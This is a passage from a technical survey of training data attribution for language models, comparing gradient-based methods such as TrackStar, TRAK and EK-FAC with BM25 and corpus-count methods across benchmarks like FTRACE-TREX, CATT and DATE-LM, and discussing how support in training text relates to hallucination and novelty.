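Chang and colleagues used tail-patching because pretraining the model again without the retrieved passages would have taken too much compute. But adding a passage at the end of training can change the model much less than removing such passages from the training data would. The finished model may learn little from one more page about David's birthplace, even though it would not know the fact if it had been trained on no such pages.

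The test also favours gradient methods by its construction. One training step with step size η moves the parameters by about −η∇L(z)/√V, so the change in the answer's log-probability is roughly

η × ∇L(q)ᵀ (∇L(z) / √V)

This is a product of gradients at the same finished model from which TrackStar computes its scores, whereas BM25 uses neither the model nor its gradients. TrackStar's win on this test is therefore much less surprising than its size suggests, but it wasn't guaranteed. The plain gradient product most resembles the formula, yet the passages it retrieved raised the probability by only 0.04 points on C4. Chang and colleagues had expected that scaling gradients to unit length and using the mixed R would, if anything, lower the tail-patch score, and they concluded that these corrections mainly remove noise.

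Researchers still use the test in different forms. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) takes one step on 128 retrieved examples together. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) measures the size of the change in either direction. *Small edits, large models* (2026) evaluates relevance and the effect of removing a document separately, using TrackStar for the first and MAGIC for the second.

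Removal and retraining did confirm the gap in a small setting. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested their method on FTRACE-TREX with a small version of mT5. BM25 again found the sources far better, with an MRR of 0.77 against TRAK's 0.42. They then deleted sentences and repeated the fine-tuning. On average over 50 questions and eight models, accuracy fell by 34% when they deleted the sentences TRAK picked, by 10% when they deleted those BM25 picked, and by only 12% when they deleted the sentences labelled as stating the facts.

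When a model keeps a fact after every labelled statement of it has been removed, Park and colleagues suggest that it may be combining other facts. It could work out which country has the largest pyramid from one sentence that puts the pyramid in Giza and another that puts Giza in Egypt. It may also learn a pattern from a sentence about Bulgarians and use it to call a person from Korea "Korean". Another possibility is that the facts were already in mT5's pretraining data, and fine-tuning mostly taught it how to produce them. In that case, the examples TRAK picks would matter for answering this kind of question, and we would learn less from the result about where the facts came from.

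### Influential examples under deletion and extra weight

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) gives more reason for caution. Luo, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples and traced how the models learned to decline questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used influence functions with EK-FAC to pick the 1,600 examples predicted to encourage this behaviour most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. They then fine-tuned each model again from the start with one of these groups either deleted or given double weight, and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random examples.

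The scores did not reliably predict the effects of retraining. Deleting the encouraging examples did not consistently make a model decline less, nor did doubling their weight consistently make it decline more. The effects were weak, often no better than those of random examples, and sometimes opposite to the prediction. Changing the weight or the number of examples did not produce a consistent pattern.

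Luo and colleagues found much the same when they traced refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a test of such refusals, before any change. Its score fell to 0.825 whether they deleted the encouraging examples or the discouraging ones, and to 0.806 when they deleted random examples.

However, the behaviour changed a good deal when the researchers kept the questions in the selected examples but replaced the answers. Replacing the answers in the encouraging examples with ones that agree to the request cut the HarmBench score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. An influence score can therefore find places where different text would change a model, even when the existing text made little difference. The same might be true of TrackStar's passages, since tail-patching measures how much a passage can change a finished model,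 not how much the model depended on it.

The study doesn't show that TrackStar fails, because it used a different score, examined fine-tuning instead of pretraining, and traced a habit instead of facts. In the grammar study by Dai and colleagues, deleting influential text did more harm than deleting random text. But they trained small models from scratch, so the behaviour had to come from their training text. A model may already have the behaviour before fine-tuning.

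In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee think this explains similar failures in their own July 2026 experiments. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and traced seven habits, including telling upset users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain such wording. Yet whichever method they used to rate the examples, deleting the 10% rated most responsible did not make the model say it less. Deletion clearly beat chance only for refusal.

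They also ran a test in which they knew the source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, with 6,000 harmless ones, and had each method choose 6,000 to delete. The financial advice made up 71% of EK-FAC's choices, and after retraining, harmful answers fell from 18.7% to 12.2%, not much below the 13.9% after random deletion. When a language model simply read the examples and chose, the advice made up 97% of its choices, and the harmful answers disappeared after retraining.

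## A controlled test with invented facts: the CATT benchmark

The facts in FTRACE-TREX are real, so a model may already have been trained on them in pretraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Steven Yu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT, which avoids this problem by using invented facts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on documents about invented functions and rules, so the model could have learned the answers only from these documents. They could then change the documents in controlled ways and see which changes made tracing fail.

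### Invented functions and sorting rules

The first task, Function Bindings, teaches the model functions that each return one fixed value. For example, f7 returns v7 for every whole number. The researchers added both names to the model's vocabulary as new tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and come in seven genres, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. An example query is "The output of f7(67) is". Every query contains the phrase "the output of" and applies a function to a number from 1 to 100. Neither appears in the training documents, so the model can't answer by reciting a training sentence.

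The second task, Rule Routings, teaches rules for sorting everyday objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. For example, luggage with a red strap goes to Birch and all other luggage goes to Cedar, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document lists eight worked cases and then states the rule. A query describes a combination of properties that is not in the documents and uses a new word for the object, such as "valise" instead of "suitcase".

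The main experiments use 50 facts, with N documents for each. The researchers varied N from 1 to 50 to imitate the way many web pages state the same fact in different words. For Function Bindings, they also made a version of the corpus with one distractor per document. Each distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(41) is v7", that copies the query's wording and ends in the right answer but is about a different function.

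The score is Recall@N, the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranks in its top N. If f7 has ten documents and the method ranks six of them in its top ten, the score is 0.6. A random ranking would score about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors, whatever the value of N.

The models learned most of the facts. On Function Bindings, they answered 89% of queries correctly with one document per fact and 100% with five or more. With distractors, accuracy ranged from 78% to 99%. Accuracy on the rules rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with 50.

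### How the methods fared

One of the methods in the test was TRAK, which deserves a fuller explanation. *TRAK* treats the finished model as if its output changed linearly with its parameters. This turns training into logistic regression, a simple statistical model with a well-known formula for the effect of removing one example. TRAK also compresses each gradient by random projection. Its score for training example z and query q is then

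score(z, q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p)

where φ is a compressed gradient, ΦᵀΦ is a table of how the training gradients vary together, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct output for z. The last factor gives little weight to examples that the model already predicts well. The published method averages over several models trained on random parts of the data, but Yu and colleagues used one model at a time.

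The table gives Recall@N at both ends of the range for Function Bindings, and at N = 50 for the rules:

| Method | N = 1 | N = 50 | N = 1, distractors | N = 50, distractors | Rules, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
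| Gradient product | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The two best gradient methods did worse when a fact was repeated in more documents, and they failed when distractors were added. As a group, the distractors do not seem to have helped the models answer, since models trained with them were less accurate than models trained without them. Individual distractors could still have influenced the answer, because each one trains the model to produce v7 after "The output of".

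Some of these failures have causes specific to the test. TRAK's failure is due in large part to compression. With 126,976 numbers per gradient instead of the published 4,000, it scored 0.97 at N = 1 and 0.51 at N = 50. The version of TrackStar in the table lacks the optimiser correction and the curvature estimate that mixes in the queries. Chang and colleagues added that estimate to weaken whatever the queries have in common. The distractors copy those common features, so the complete method might do better.

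Some of the change between the two columns could also come from how often the model saw each document, rather than from N itself. The researchers trained every model for about 1,000 steps, or twice that with distractors, so the model went through its 50 documents 200 times at N = 1 but went through 2,500 documents only four times at N = 50.

### Why BM25 succeeds here and trails in another benchmark

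BM25 does well on Function Bindings because the token f7 occurs in every document that teaches the function and in no others. A distractor matches more of the query's other words and is much shorter, both of which raise its BM25 score, but a match on the rare name f7 usually raises the score more. BM25 does just as well on the rules because each category of objects has its own property words, and the query must contain some of them.

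Ordinary prose rarely contains such distinctive names. "David" and "Paris" appear on many pages unrelated to the painter's birth, and a page that states his birthplace may call him "the artist who painted the dying Marat". A query about a model's tone or reasoning may not contain a distinctive name. Yu and colleagues list BM25's success as a weakness of their benchmark.

BM25 does worse than other methods on a benchmark where the names in a query don't help find its sources. For *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on about 5,500 short factual items, in some of which the correct answer was consistently swapped for a wrong one. One altered item says that Caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. After training, a model might complete "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada" instead of the correct "Italy". The task is to find the training items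 with the same swap. Since these are about other subjects, the query shares almost no rare words with them.

On the largest of the three models, with eight billion parameters, BM25 ranked 31% of the sources in its top 50, while a comparison of unit-length gradients ranked 63% in its top 50. On an older FTRACE benchmark, with the same model, BM25 found 87% and the gradient method 26%. Which method does better therefore depends on whether the benchmark's designer chose queries that share a rare name with their sources.

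Not every gradient method does well on the new benchmark, however. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the plain gradient product found only 23% of the sources, fewer than BM25, while similarity of internal representations found as many as the unit-length gradients. The last two methods differed when Jiao and colleagues deleted the ten top-ranked items for each swap and fine-tuned the model again. The model still gave the swapped answer to 1% of the queries when unit-length gradients had ranked the items, 20% when internal representations had, and 27% when BM25 had.

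Matching the answer "Canada" to a swap taught with other subjects is also a different task from finding a page about f7. No training item gives Ferrero's place of death. The model has learned to replace one country with another, and the benchmark tests whether a method can find the examples of that replacement.

### Dividing a document's influence among its tokens

The gradient methods failed on CATT even though the documents plainly contained the facts. To find out why, Yu and colleagues looked at the scores of individual tokens. The loss on a document is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is also a sum, and so is its influence score:

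score(z, q) = Σₜ scoreₜ(z, q)

Grosse and colleagues had used this split to colour the parts of a training sequence that mattered most, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from a single token's score. The gradient at one position depends on all the text before it, through the model's internal activity, and on the text after it, through the error signals. If a model gathers a sentence's information at the full stop, the full stop could get the high score. Their display also colours the token before the one being predicted, so in "President George Washington" the colour for predicting "George" falls on "President". They found it hard to interpret whether a token's score was positive or negative.

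Other methods estimate which tokens matter. Grosse and colleagues also estimated the effect of erasing a token, either by dropping it from the loss or by blanking it in the input. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* makes two altered copies of the model and measures how much the log-probability of each training token differs between them.

The usual document score averages the token scores, which can rank a short distractor above a longer, more useful document. In an invented example, a 240-token tutorial on f7 has ten tokens that score 1 each and 230 that score −0.02 each, while a 12-token distractor has tokens that score 0.1 each. The tutorial has the higher total, 5.4 against 1.2, but its average is only 0.02 against the distractor's 0.1, so the distractor ranks first. If we average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the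 tutorial ranks first, by 1 to 0.1.

Something like this happened in CATT. With distractors, EK-FAC's recall, averaged over the values of N, was 0.06 when the researchers averaged the token scores and 0.44 when they added them up. A good part of its failure came from dividing by document length, which didn't matter for Grosse and colleagues because all of their sequences were equally long. Using only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the recall to 0.87. Without distractors, the documents have similar lengths, so adding or averaging makes no difference. Using only the top ten tokens still raised EK-FAC's recall from 0.59 to 0.89 there, because the many irrelevant tokens no longer outweighed the few relevant ones.

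Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, found a similar problem with real web text. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens and used EK-FAC to find the documents that made it produce toxic language. Deleting the top 10% of documents and retraining cut toxicity by at most a tenth. Many documents had scored highly because of punctuation and words like "the". The researchers then scored individual tokens, subtracted each token's influence on harmless text, selected 2% of all tokens, and trained new models to avoid predicting them. This cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten, although penalising text is a stronger measure than deleting it.

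The ten-token remedy also calls for caution, because simply taking the highest-scoring tokens worked poorly for Coalson and colleagues. They instead favoured documents with many high-scoring tokens. Grosse and colleagues likewise usually skipped sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens. In CATT, a few high scores usually mean that the document states the fact, but in a large web corpus they may often be noise.

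### The factor 1 − p

The loss that models train on, cross-entropy, makes the problem worse by giving the least weight to the tokens that the model has learned best. If p is the probability of the correct token, cross-entropy is −log p. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The slopes of the two with respect to p are

cross-entropy: −1 / p

negative log-odds: −1 / (p(1 − p))

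The first slope is 1 − p times the second. The probability depends on the parameters in the same way in both cases, so the chain rule carries this ratio over to the gradients:

∇L(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) × ∇L(negative log-odds)

The two gradients point in the same direction, but at p = 0.99 the cross-entropy gradient is one hundredth as long as the other.

This is the saturation that Chang and colleagues suspected behind their results for common facts. Replacing cross-entropy with the negative log-odds undoes it.

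TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, but then multiplies each document's score by 1 − p, with p averaged over the document's tokens. In the corpus with distractors, this factor was 0.007 to 0.009 for the documents that state the facts, because the model had nearly memorised them. It was 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, because they contain random numbers that the model can't predict. The distractors therefore got roughly 20 to 30 times as much weight, which was enough to put one of them first for every query.

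The factor belongs in the influence formula because one more copy of a token that the model already predicts almost perfectly would change the model very little. Without the factor, the formula identifies documents containing text that pushes the model towards the answer, however well the model has learned them, instead of estimating what more training on a document would do. Only retraining can show whether removing the factor also gives better predictions about the effect of removing documents.

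### What the two remedies achieve

The clearest case in the paper is the plain gradient product at N = 50 with distractors. Its recall was 0.01 in the standard version, 0.30 with only the ten highest tokens, 0.35 with the negative log-odds, and 1.00 with both. Averages over the values of N give a less tidy picture:

| Method and task | Standard | Top ten tokens | Log-odds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
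| Gradient product, distractors | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| EK-FAC, distractors | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| TrackStar, distractors | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gradient product, rules | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, rules | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

For six methods, using both remedies raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points on average across all tasks. In one rule document, the names of objects had the highest cross-entropy scores, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds, the names of the queues scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

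The near-perfect scores on Function Bindings may partly reflect a shortcut that the task allows. Each function has its own answer, so v7 occurs only in the documents about f7 and in their distractors. A fact document repeats v7 several times, while a distractor contains it once. A method could therefore score very well by detecting training on v7 without connecting it to f7. That shortcut fails for the rules, because every document contains both "Cedar" and "Birch", and even EK-FAC with both remedies reached only 0.55 on them. Real facts are more like the rules in this respect, since many questions have the answer "Paris".

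### Retraining on FTRACE-TREX

FTRACE-TREX provides a test with real facts. Yu and colleagues chose 50 facts that a small version of mT5 had learned in fine-tuning. Of the 1.56 million training examples, 11,522 state one of these facts. For each method, the researchers removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy on the 50 facts fell.

| Examples removed | Fall in accuracy, in points | With log-odds | Share of the stating examples removed |
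|---|---|---|---|
| Top for TRAK | 8 | 40 | 13%, then 24% |
| Top for EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 17%, then 27% |
| Top for the gradient product | 7 | 22 | 8%, then 17% |
| Top for BM25 | 15 | – | 76% |
| All that state the facts | 9 | – | 100% |

Using the log-odds improved every gradient method, and TRAK's effect grew by a factor of 4.9. These results are better evidence for the log-odds than the CATT scores are, because they measure what happens when the text is removed. The ten-token remedy made little difference here, changing the fall by at most six points in either direction.

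However, TRAK's gain starts from a low base. Park and colleagues had measured a fall of 34% from perfect accuracy with their own version, which combined ten models. In the new experiment, a model retrained on all the data got only 86% of the 50 facts right, and the researchers measured falls from that figure.

Removing every example that states the facts lowered the model's score by only 9 points, so most of what the better methods found must be something else. Some of it taught the model the form of an answer. With the log-odds, removing TRAK's and EK-FAC's choices also lowered scores on other facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces, by 12 and 15 points, while removing the examples that state the 50 facts lowered them by 1 point. Scores on other kinds of facts hardly fell. The methods found text that affects the answers, but much of it is not text anyone would cite as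 a source.

### From 5,000 documents to a pretraining corpus

CATT's main experiments use 50 facts, and their largest corpus has 5,000 documents and fewer than 630,000 tokens, while C4 has 365 million passages. Tracing may get harder with more facts as well as more documents. When the researchers doubled the number of functions to 100, with ten documents for each, EK-FAC's standard recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22. With both remedies, recall stayed at 1.00.

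Fine-tuning on such narrow text also produces an unusual model. A model trained on the functions with distractors scored 19.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, compared with 49.5% for the original. In pretraining, each fact appears among billions of unrelated tokens and the model is much less likely to memorise whole documents, so the factor 1 − p may do less harm there. Every CATT answer is also a single token, whereas an answer of several sentences could draw on different documents at each step. Someone tracing a real model also has no list of true sources to help decide whether ten tokens is the right number to keep.

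Computation is another obstacle. Scoring 5,000 documents with EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods took 39 hours on one A100 GPU, including the scores for individual tokens, while BM25 took about six seconds. At that rate, C4 would take nearly three million GPU-hours. Faster software helps. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several gradient methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four newer GPUs, but each speed test covered only 512 training sequences. For a full pretraining corpus, it is more practical to use token-level scores to rerank a few thousand candidates from a word search, but that would bring back the filter's bias towards shared words.

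## Finding outputs with little support in the training text

BM25 and influence functions rank some training sequence first even when no sequence supports the model's output, such as a birthplace for a painter the model invented. The order of the list is therefore not enough to identify outputs with little support. To find them, we need a score that has a meaning outside the ranking, such as how often the same token follows the same context in the corpus.

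### Counting what follows the longest match

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, turned the corpus itself into a language model, using the search engine that OLMoTrace later adopted. To estimate the probability of a token, their program looks in the corpus for the text that comes before it. If the full context never occurs, the program drops tokens from the front until the rest occurs at least once. Then it counts what comes next:

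P(token | context) = count(s followed by the token) / count(s)

Here s is the longest ending of the context that occurs in the corpus. A suffix array makes both counts fast.

Two invented examples, which count each word as one token, show how much the estimate can vary. In the first, a model writes "The French painter Jacques-Louis David was born into a prosperous family in Paris." The 12 words before "Paris" occur 300 times in the corpus, mostly in copies of one encyclopedia article, and "Paris" follows them 295 times. The estimated probability of "Paris" is therefore 295/300, or about 0.98.

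The model then adds, "His Roman landlady bred parrots." The corpus never contains "Roman landlady bred", so s shrinks to "landlady bred", which occurs 40 times. The next word is "dogs" four times, "cats" three times, "parrots" once, and various other words the rest of the time. "Parrots" therefore gets 1/40, or 0.025, and even "dogs" gets only 0.10.

If "parrots" had never followed "landlady bred", the estimate would be zero. Many older programs of this kind would instead have shortened the context until they found text that "parrots" did follow, hiding the lack of support.

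### How accurate the counts are

Liu and colleagues tested these estimates on human-written documents. They indexed 360 billion tokens of the Pile, an open training corpus, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test set. They counted a prediction as correct if the actual next token had an estimate above 0.5.

| Tokens tested | Correct |
|---|---|
| All, using only the four tokens before | 29% |
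| All, using the longest match | 47% |
| Longest match of 15 tokens or more | Over 75% |
| Only one continuation in the corpus | 75% |
| Only one continuation, and a match of 13 tokens or more | Over 80% |

The median match was six tokens long, and more than 90% of matches had at least four tokens. Our "Paris", with a 12-token match, has much more exact support than a typical token, and "parrots", with a two-token match, is in the bottom tenth. The number of times a match occurred made little difference to the accuracy. The length of the match for "Paris" is therefore better evidence than its 300 occurrences, many of which are copies.

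In this test, 53% of the tokens failed, even though people wrote all of them. A low estimate is therefore normal in ordinary writing and isn't enough to show that a token is an error.

The counts are also poor at predicting the first token of a name that answers a factual question, which is the prediction a person tracing facts most needs. They are good at completing long words like "hippopotamus" and phrases like "born in". As with OLMoTrace's highlights, a small change in wording is enough to remove the support for "Paris".

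The estimates do contain information that a neural model lacks. When Llama 2 gave a very low probability to the token a person had written, the counts still favoured that token more than 20% of the time, or 50% of the time if the corpus had only one continuation. Adding the counts also improved GPT-J's predictions, even though GPT-J had trained on the Pile itself. Text can therefore strongly support a token even if the model learned little from that text.

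### Confident tokens without a match

In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested whether a model is most confident when it is reciting training text. They had Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile, continue quotations from Wikipedia articles on genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography. From the 800 continuations, they collected every run of six tokens in which the model gave each token a probability of at least 0.9.

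Only 41% of the 4,701 runs occurred anywhere in the Pile, ranging from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs. The researchers found this surprising, but the tests on human writing suggest a similar rate. If the median match before a token is six tokens long, about half of all six-token runs in ordinary documents occur in the Pile. The model's confident runs were therefore no easier to find than text by people who weren't copying, although the subjects differed.

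Some of the missing runs may be in the corpus, because Pythia and the index split text into tokens differently, which can cause the search to miss a run. About a fifth of the runs repeated part of the prompt, and a model can assign high probability to words in its prompt whatever its training text contains.

A match can also be uninformative. For drugs, half of the runs occurred more than 50 times. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that very high counts usually came from standard text such as licence terms and web-page code. Across all four subjects, about 20% of the runs had few enough matches for a person to read them all.

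### Word counts as a warning of wrong answers

Many people want to measure support to catch hallucinations, models' fluent but false statements. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether word counts help detect them. They built a suffix array over the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open corpus, and used the RedPajama-INCITE models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, which were trained on that corpus.

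The models answered questions from three collections. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain factual questions with no accompanying text. CoQA questions come with a passage, and the answer is usually a short phrase from it. In the main results, an answer counted as a hallucination if it did not exactly match a reference answer, so correct answers that were worded differently also counted as hallucinations.

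For each question, the researchers counted how often every run of one to five tokens appears in the corpus, then averaged the counts. They did the same for runs of one and two tokens in the answer, and also counted the whole answer. GPT-4o picked out key phrases from each question, such as "authors of Communist Manifesto", and they counted those too. For comparison, they recorded the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

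Each feature was judged by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Counts from the question reached about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open and showed no measurable connection with correctness on CoQA. The model's log-probability had a higher AUROC than any count on all three datasets.

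Answers that were very common in the training text were often wrong, because they tended to be stock text. But among less common answers, which were more often real names, those with higher counts were more likely to be right. On CoQA, the count of the whole answer was strongly related to correctness, though less so when correctness was judged more leniently.

Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. A classifier that guesses would therefore score 50%. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the decision trees ask at most three yes-or-no questions about the features:

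| Questions | Log-probability, single threshold | Log-probability, decision tree | Log-probabilities and counts, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The last column also includes the log-probability of the question. The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are about as small as the variation between runs. On NQ-Open, where the log-probability was a poor predictor, the gain is 14 points over the tree and 8.5 over the simple threshold. Even this result is uncertain, because accuracy with the threshold had a standard deviation of 12.6 points over five runs. The NQ-Open results were steadier under the lenient test, where the log-probability alone was no better than chance and adding the other features raised the tree's accuracy from 50% to 61%.

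Part of the gain may have little to do with knowledge. The model sometimes answered a question with "Q:", the marker that introduced each question in its prompt. All such answers have identical counts, so a classifier can learn to reject them as a group. Rejecting them is useful, but a simple rule that filters out the string "Q:" would do the same without needing counts from 1.3 trillion tokens.

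The researchers also tried a score closer to the infini-gram estimate. It takes every run of n tokens and averages

log((count of the run + ε) / (count of the run without its last token + ε))

where ε is 0.00000001 and prevents division by zero. This score helped less than the raw counts, and on NQ-Open the three-question tree did worse with it (55.2%) than without it. The formula has a flaw that may contribute. If a run is missing from the corpus and so is its shorter version, the fraction is ε/ε, which equals 1, and the logarithm is 0. That is the best score possible, the same as for a run whose last token always follows. In the NQ-Open questions, 21% of the four-token runs are missing from RedPajama, so about a fifth of the five-token runs would get a perfect score for having no support at all.

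In the same questions, 44% of the five-token runs do not occur in the corpus, and many of these are ordinary phrases such as "asked king to send him". People often ask questions in word sequences that are new to a model, and it often answers them correctly. Exact counts therefore make a question look less familiar than it is.

### Counting pairs of names

Names vary less than the words around them, so counting only names can make counts less sensitive to wording. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks each sentence as a model writes it. A small model extracts the claims, each with two names and a relation, and a program counts the 1,000-token passages in the corpus that contain both names. If the count is zero, the program retrieves documents and has the model write the sentence again.

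In one example, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. After a first search, it correctly named Xawery Żuławski as the director but then gave his mother's name as Anna Żuławski. These two names never occur together in the four trillion tokens of OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. The program searched again, and the model corrected the answer to Małgorzata Braunek.

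A positive count is much weaker evidence than a zero count. Min and colleagues took 200 wrong answers from each of two question collections and had GPT-5.2 mark the false sentences. The zero-count rule had flagged about half of them. For 59% to 68% of the sentences it missed, the two names occurred together in the corpus but in a different relation.

The check used only questions that the system had answered wrongly, so it doesn't show how often the rule flags a true sentence. The whole system improved the answers. On one collection, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model got 33% exactly right, compared with 25% for the best rival method. But this result also depends on the documents the program retrieved after each warning.

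In the same experiment, the model without retrieval answered 13% of questions correctly when the names in them never occurred in its corpus, and only 26% when the names occurred more than 5,000 times on average. These questions require several facts in a row, and frequent mentions of a person in the corpus don't guarantee that the model will get any of those facts right.

### Searching for a passage with the same meaning

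Counting names still misses a passage that identifies David only as the painter of the dying Marat. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, search by meaning instead, and they reverse the usual question of attribution. They ask which outputs have no close relative anywhere in the pretraining corpus, and call such outputs novel. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut the corpus into overlapping passages of 512 tokens and turn each into an embedding with a small model called GIST.
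2. Embed the output in the same way and retrieve the 100 passages with the closest embeddings.
3. Cut the output and the retrieved passages into pieces of equal length, between 50 and 500 tokens.
4. Compare the pieces with ColBERTv2, which matches each token of the output with the most similar token in the other piece, taking context into account, and adds up the similarities.
5. Divide by the number of tokens, and keep the best score for each piece of the output.
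6. Divide that by the average score of comparable human-written text, and take the median over all the pieces.

A result of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as the human text is. An output with a result below 1 counts as more novel than the human text, and one with a result above 1 counts as less novel.

Davydov and colleagues checked whether 100 candidates were enough and found that the final best match usually came from the first 20. This suggests that the cutoff was high enough, but a passage that GIST had scored far too low would not be among the 100. Preparing the passages for two corpora took about 8,000 hours on H100 GPUs, but searches after that took little compute.

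### Why a low score needs a baseline

The last division matters most, because the same score can be low for one kind of text and high for another. Suppose an output's best match scores 0.60 per token (an invented number). If the output is a solution to a school maths problem, and new solutions by people average 0.75, the result is 0.80 and the output is unusually far from the corpus. If it is part of a rambling story, and new stories by people average 0.50, the result is 1.20 and the output is unusually close.

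Davydov and colleagues found that even text certainly absent from the corpus has a similarity well above zero, and that its scores vary systematically with the length of the pieces and the subject. Any two English passages about cooking have much in common, and the search favours passages with the relevant sentence near the start. A raw score reflects these effects as well as the novelty we want to measure.

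A good baseline therefore has the same subject and length as the output, and if possible the same prompt. In one test, the researchers gave a model the first 1,000 tokens of a Reddit text or scientific paper and compared its continuation with the author's.

The baseline text must also be absent from the corpus, which is hard to guarantee. The Reddit texts and papers came from Dolma, a collection that the models had not trained on, but a paper can turn up in several web crawls. The reference answers to public benchmarks have been online for years. If the corpus contains copies, the baseline score is too high and the model looks more original than it is.

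Changing the baseline can change the result. When the researchers replaced one benchmark's standard answers with other approved answers, the scores shifted and one comparison between two models reversed, but the main findings did not change.

### Novelty by length, subject and tuning

Davydov and colleagues applied the method to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, in versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. When the models wrote without a prompt, their text was closer to the corpus than human text was. The gap mostly narrowed as the pieces got longer, but it didn't disappear even at several hundred tokens. Exact matching would miss most of this similarity, because long runs of identical words are rare. With 1,000 tokens of human text as a prompt, SmolLM's continuations were about as novel as the human ones, and SmolLM2's were slightly less novel.

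Novelty also varied by subject. The researchers compared only correct answers or, for rewriting tasks, answers that resembled the reference, because nonsense is also far from anything in the corpus and would have counted as novel. Solutions to school maths problems were close to the human baseline, probably because there are few ways to write them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, most models' answers were further from the corpus than the reference answers were.

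Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made SmolLM2's output more novel on all three benchmarks. The most obvious explanation is that the index covers only the pretraining corpus. When asked how many people are in its family, the tuned model replied that as an AI it has no personal experiences, and the reply scored 0.52. The model almost certainly learned that reply from tuning examples, so the reply is new only relative to the pretraining corpus. The researchers mention this case but also suggest that tuning teaches models to combine information in new ways, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

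Individual scores are not very reliable. For a problem about two cars, the base and tuned models wrote almost the same correct solution, yet one scored 1.31 and the other 0.73. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered "Swallowing gum is not harmful" and scored 4.88. The tuned model gave a longer answer warning of a blockage in the digestive system, which scored 0.51. Another base-model answer, "I have no comment", scored 4.18. The highest scores belong to short answers like these, which suggests that dividing by the number of tokens doesn't fully correct for length. This could exaggerate the difference that tuning makes. Davydov and colleagues recommend using the method to compare large groups of outputs, not to judge single ones.

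The gum answers also show that novelty has little to do with accuracy. The benchmark's automatic grading accepted both, but the one with less support in the corpus is more misleading, because gum very rarely causes a blockage.

### Support and truth

The measures make different mistakes, and some mistakes are common to all of them:

| Output | Counts of exact words | Search by meaning | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
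| Stock phrases in an invented biography | Supported | Often supported, by other people's biographies | No |
| A fact from the corpus in new words | Unsupported | Usually supported | Yes |
| A popular falsehood | Supported | Supported | No |
| A correct conclusion from several passages | Often unsupported | Often unsupported | Yes |

Better search can fix the problem in the second row but not the one in the third. Many web pages discuss the myth that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years, so an output that repeats the myth would have excellent support by every measure in this section. Some of that support would come from pages that debunk the myth, since they contain the same words.

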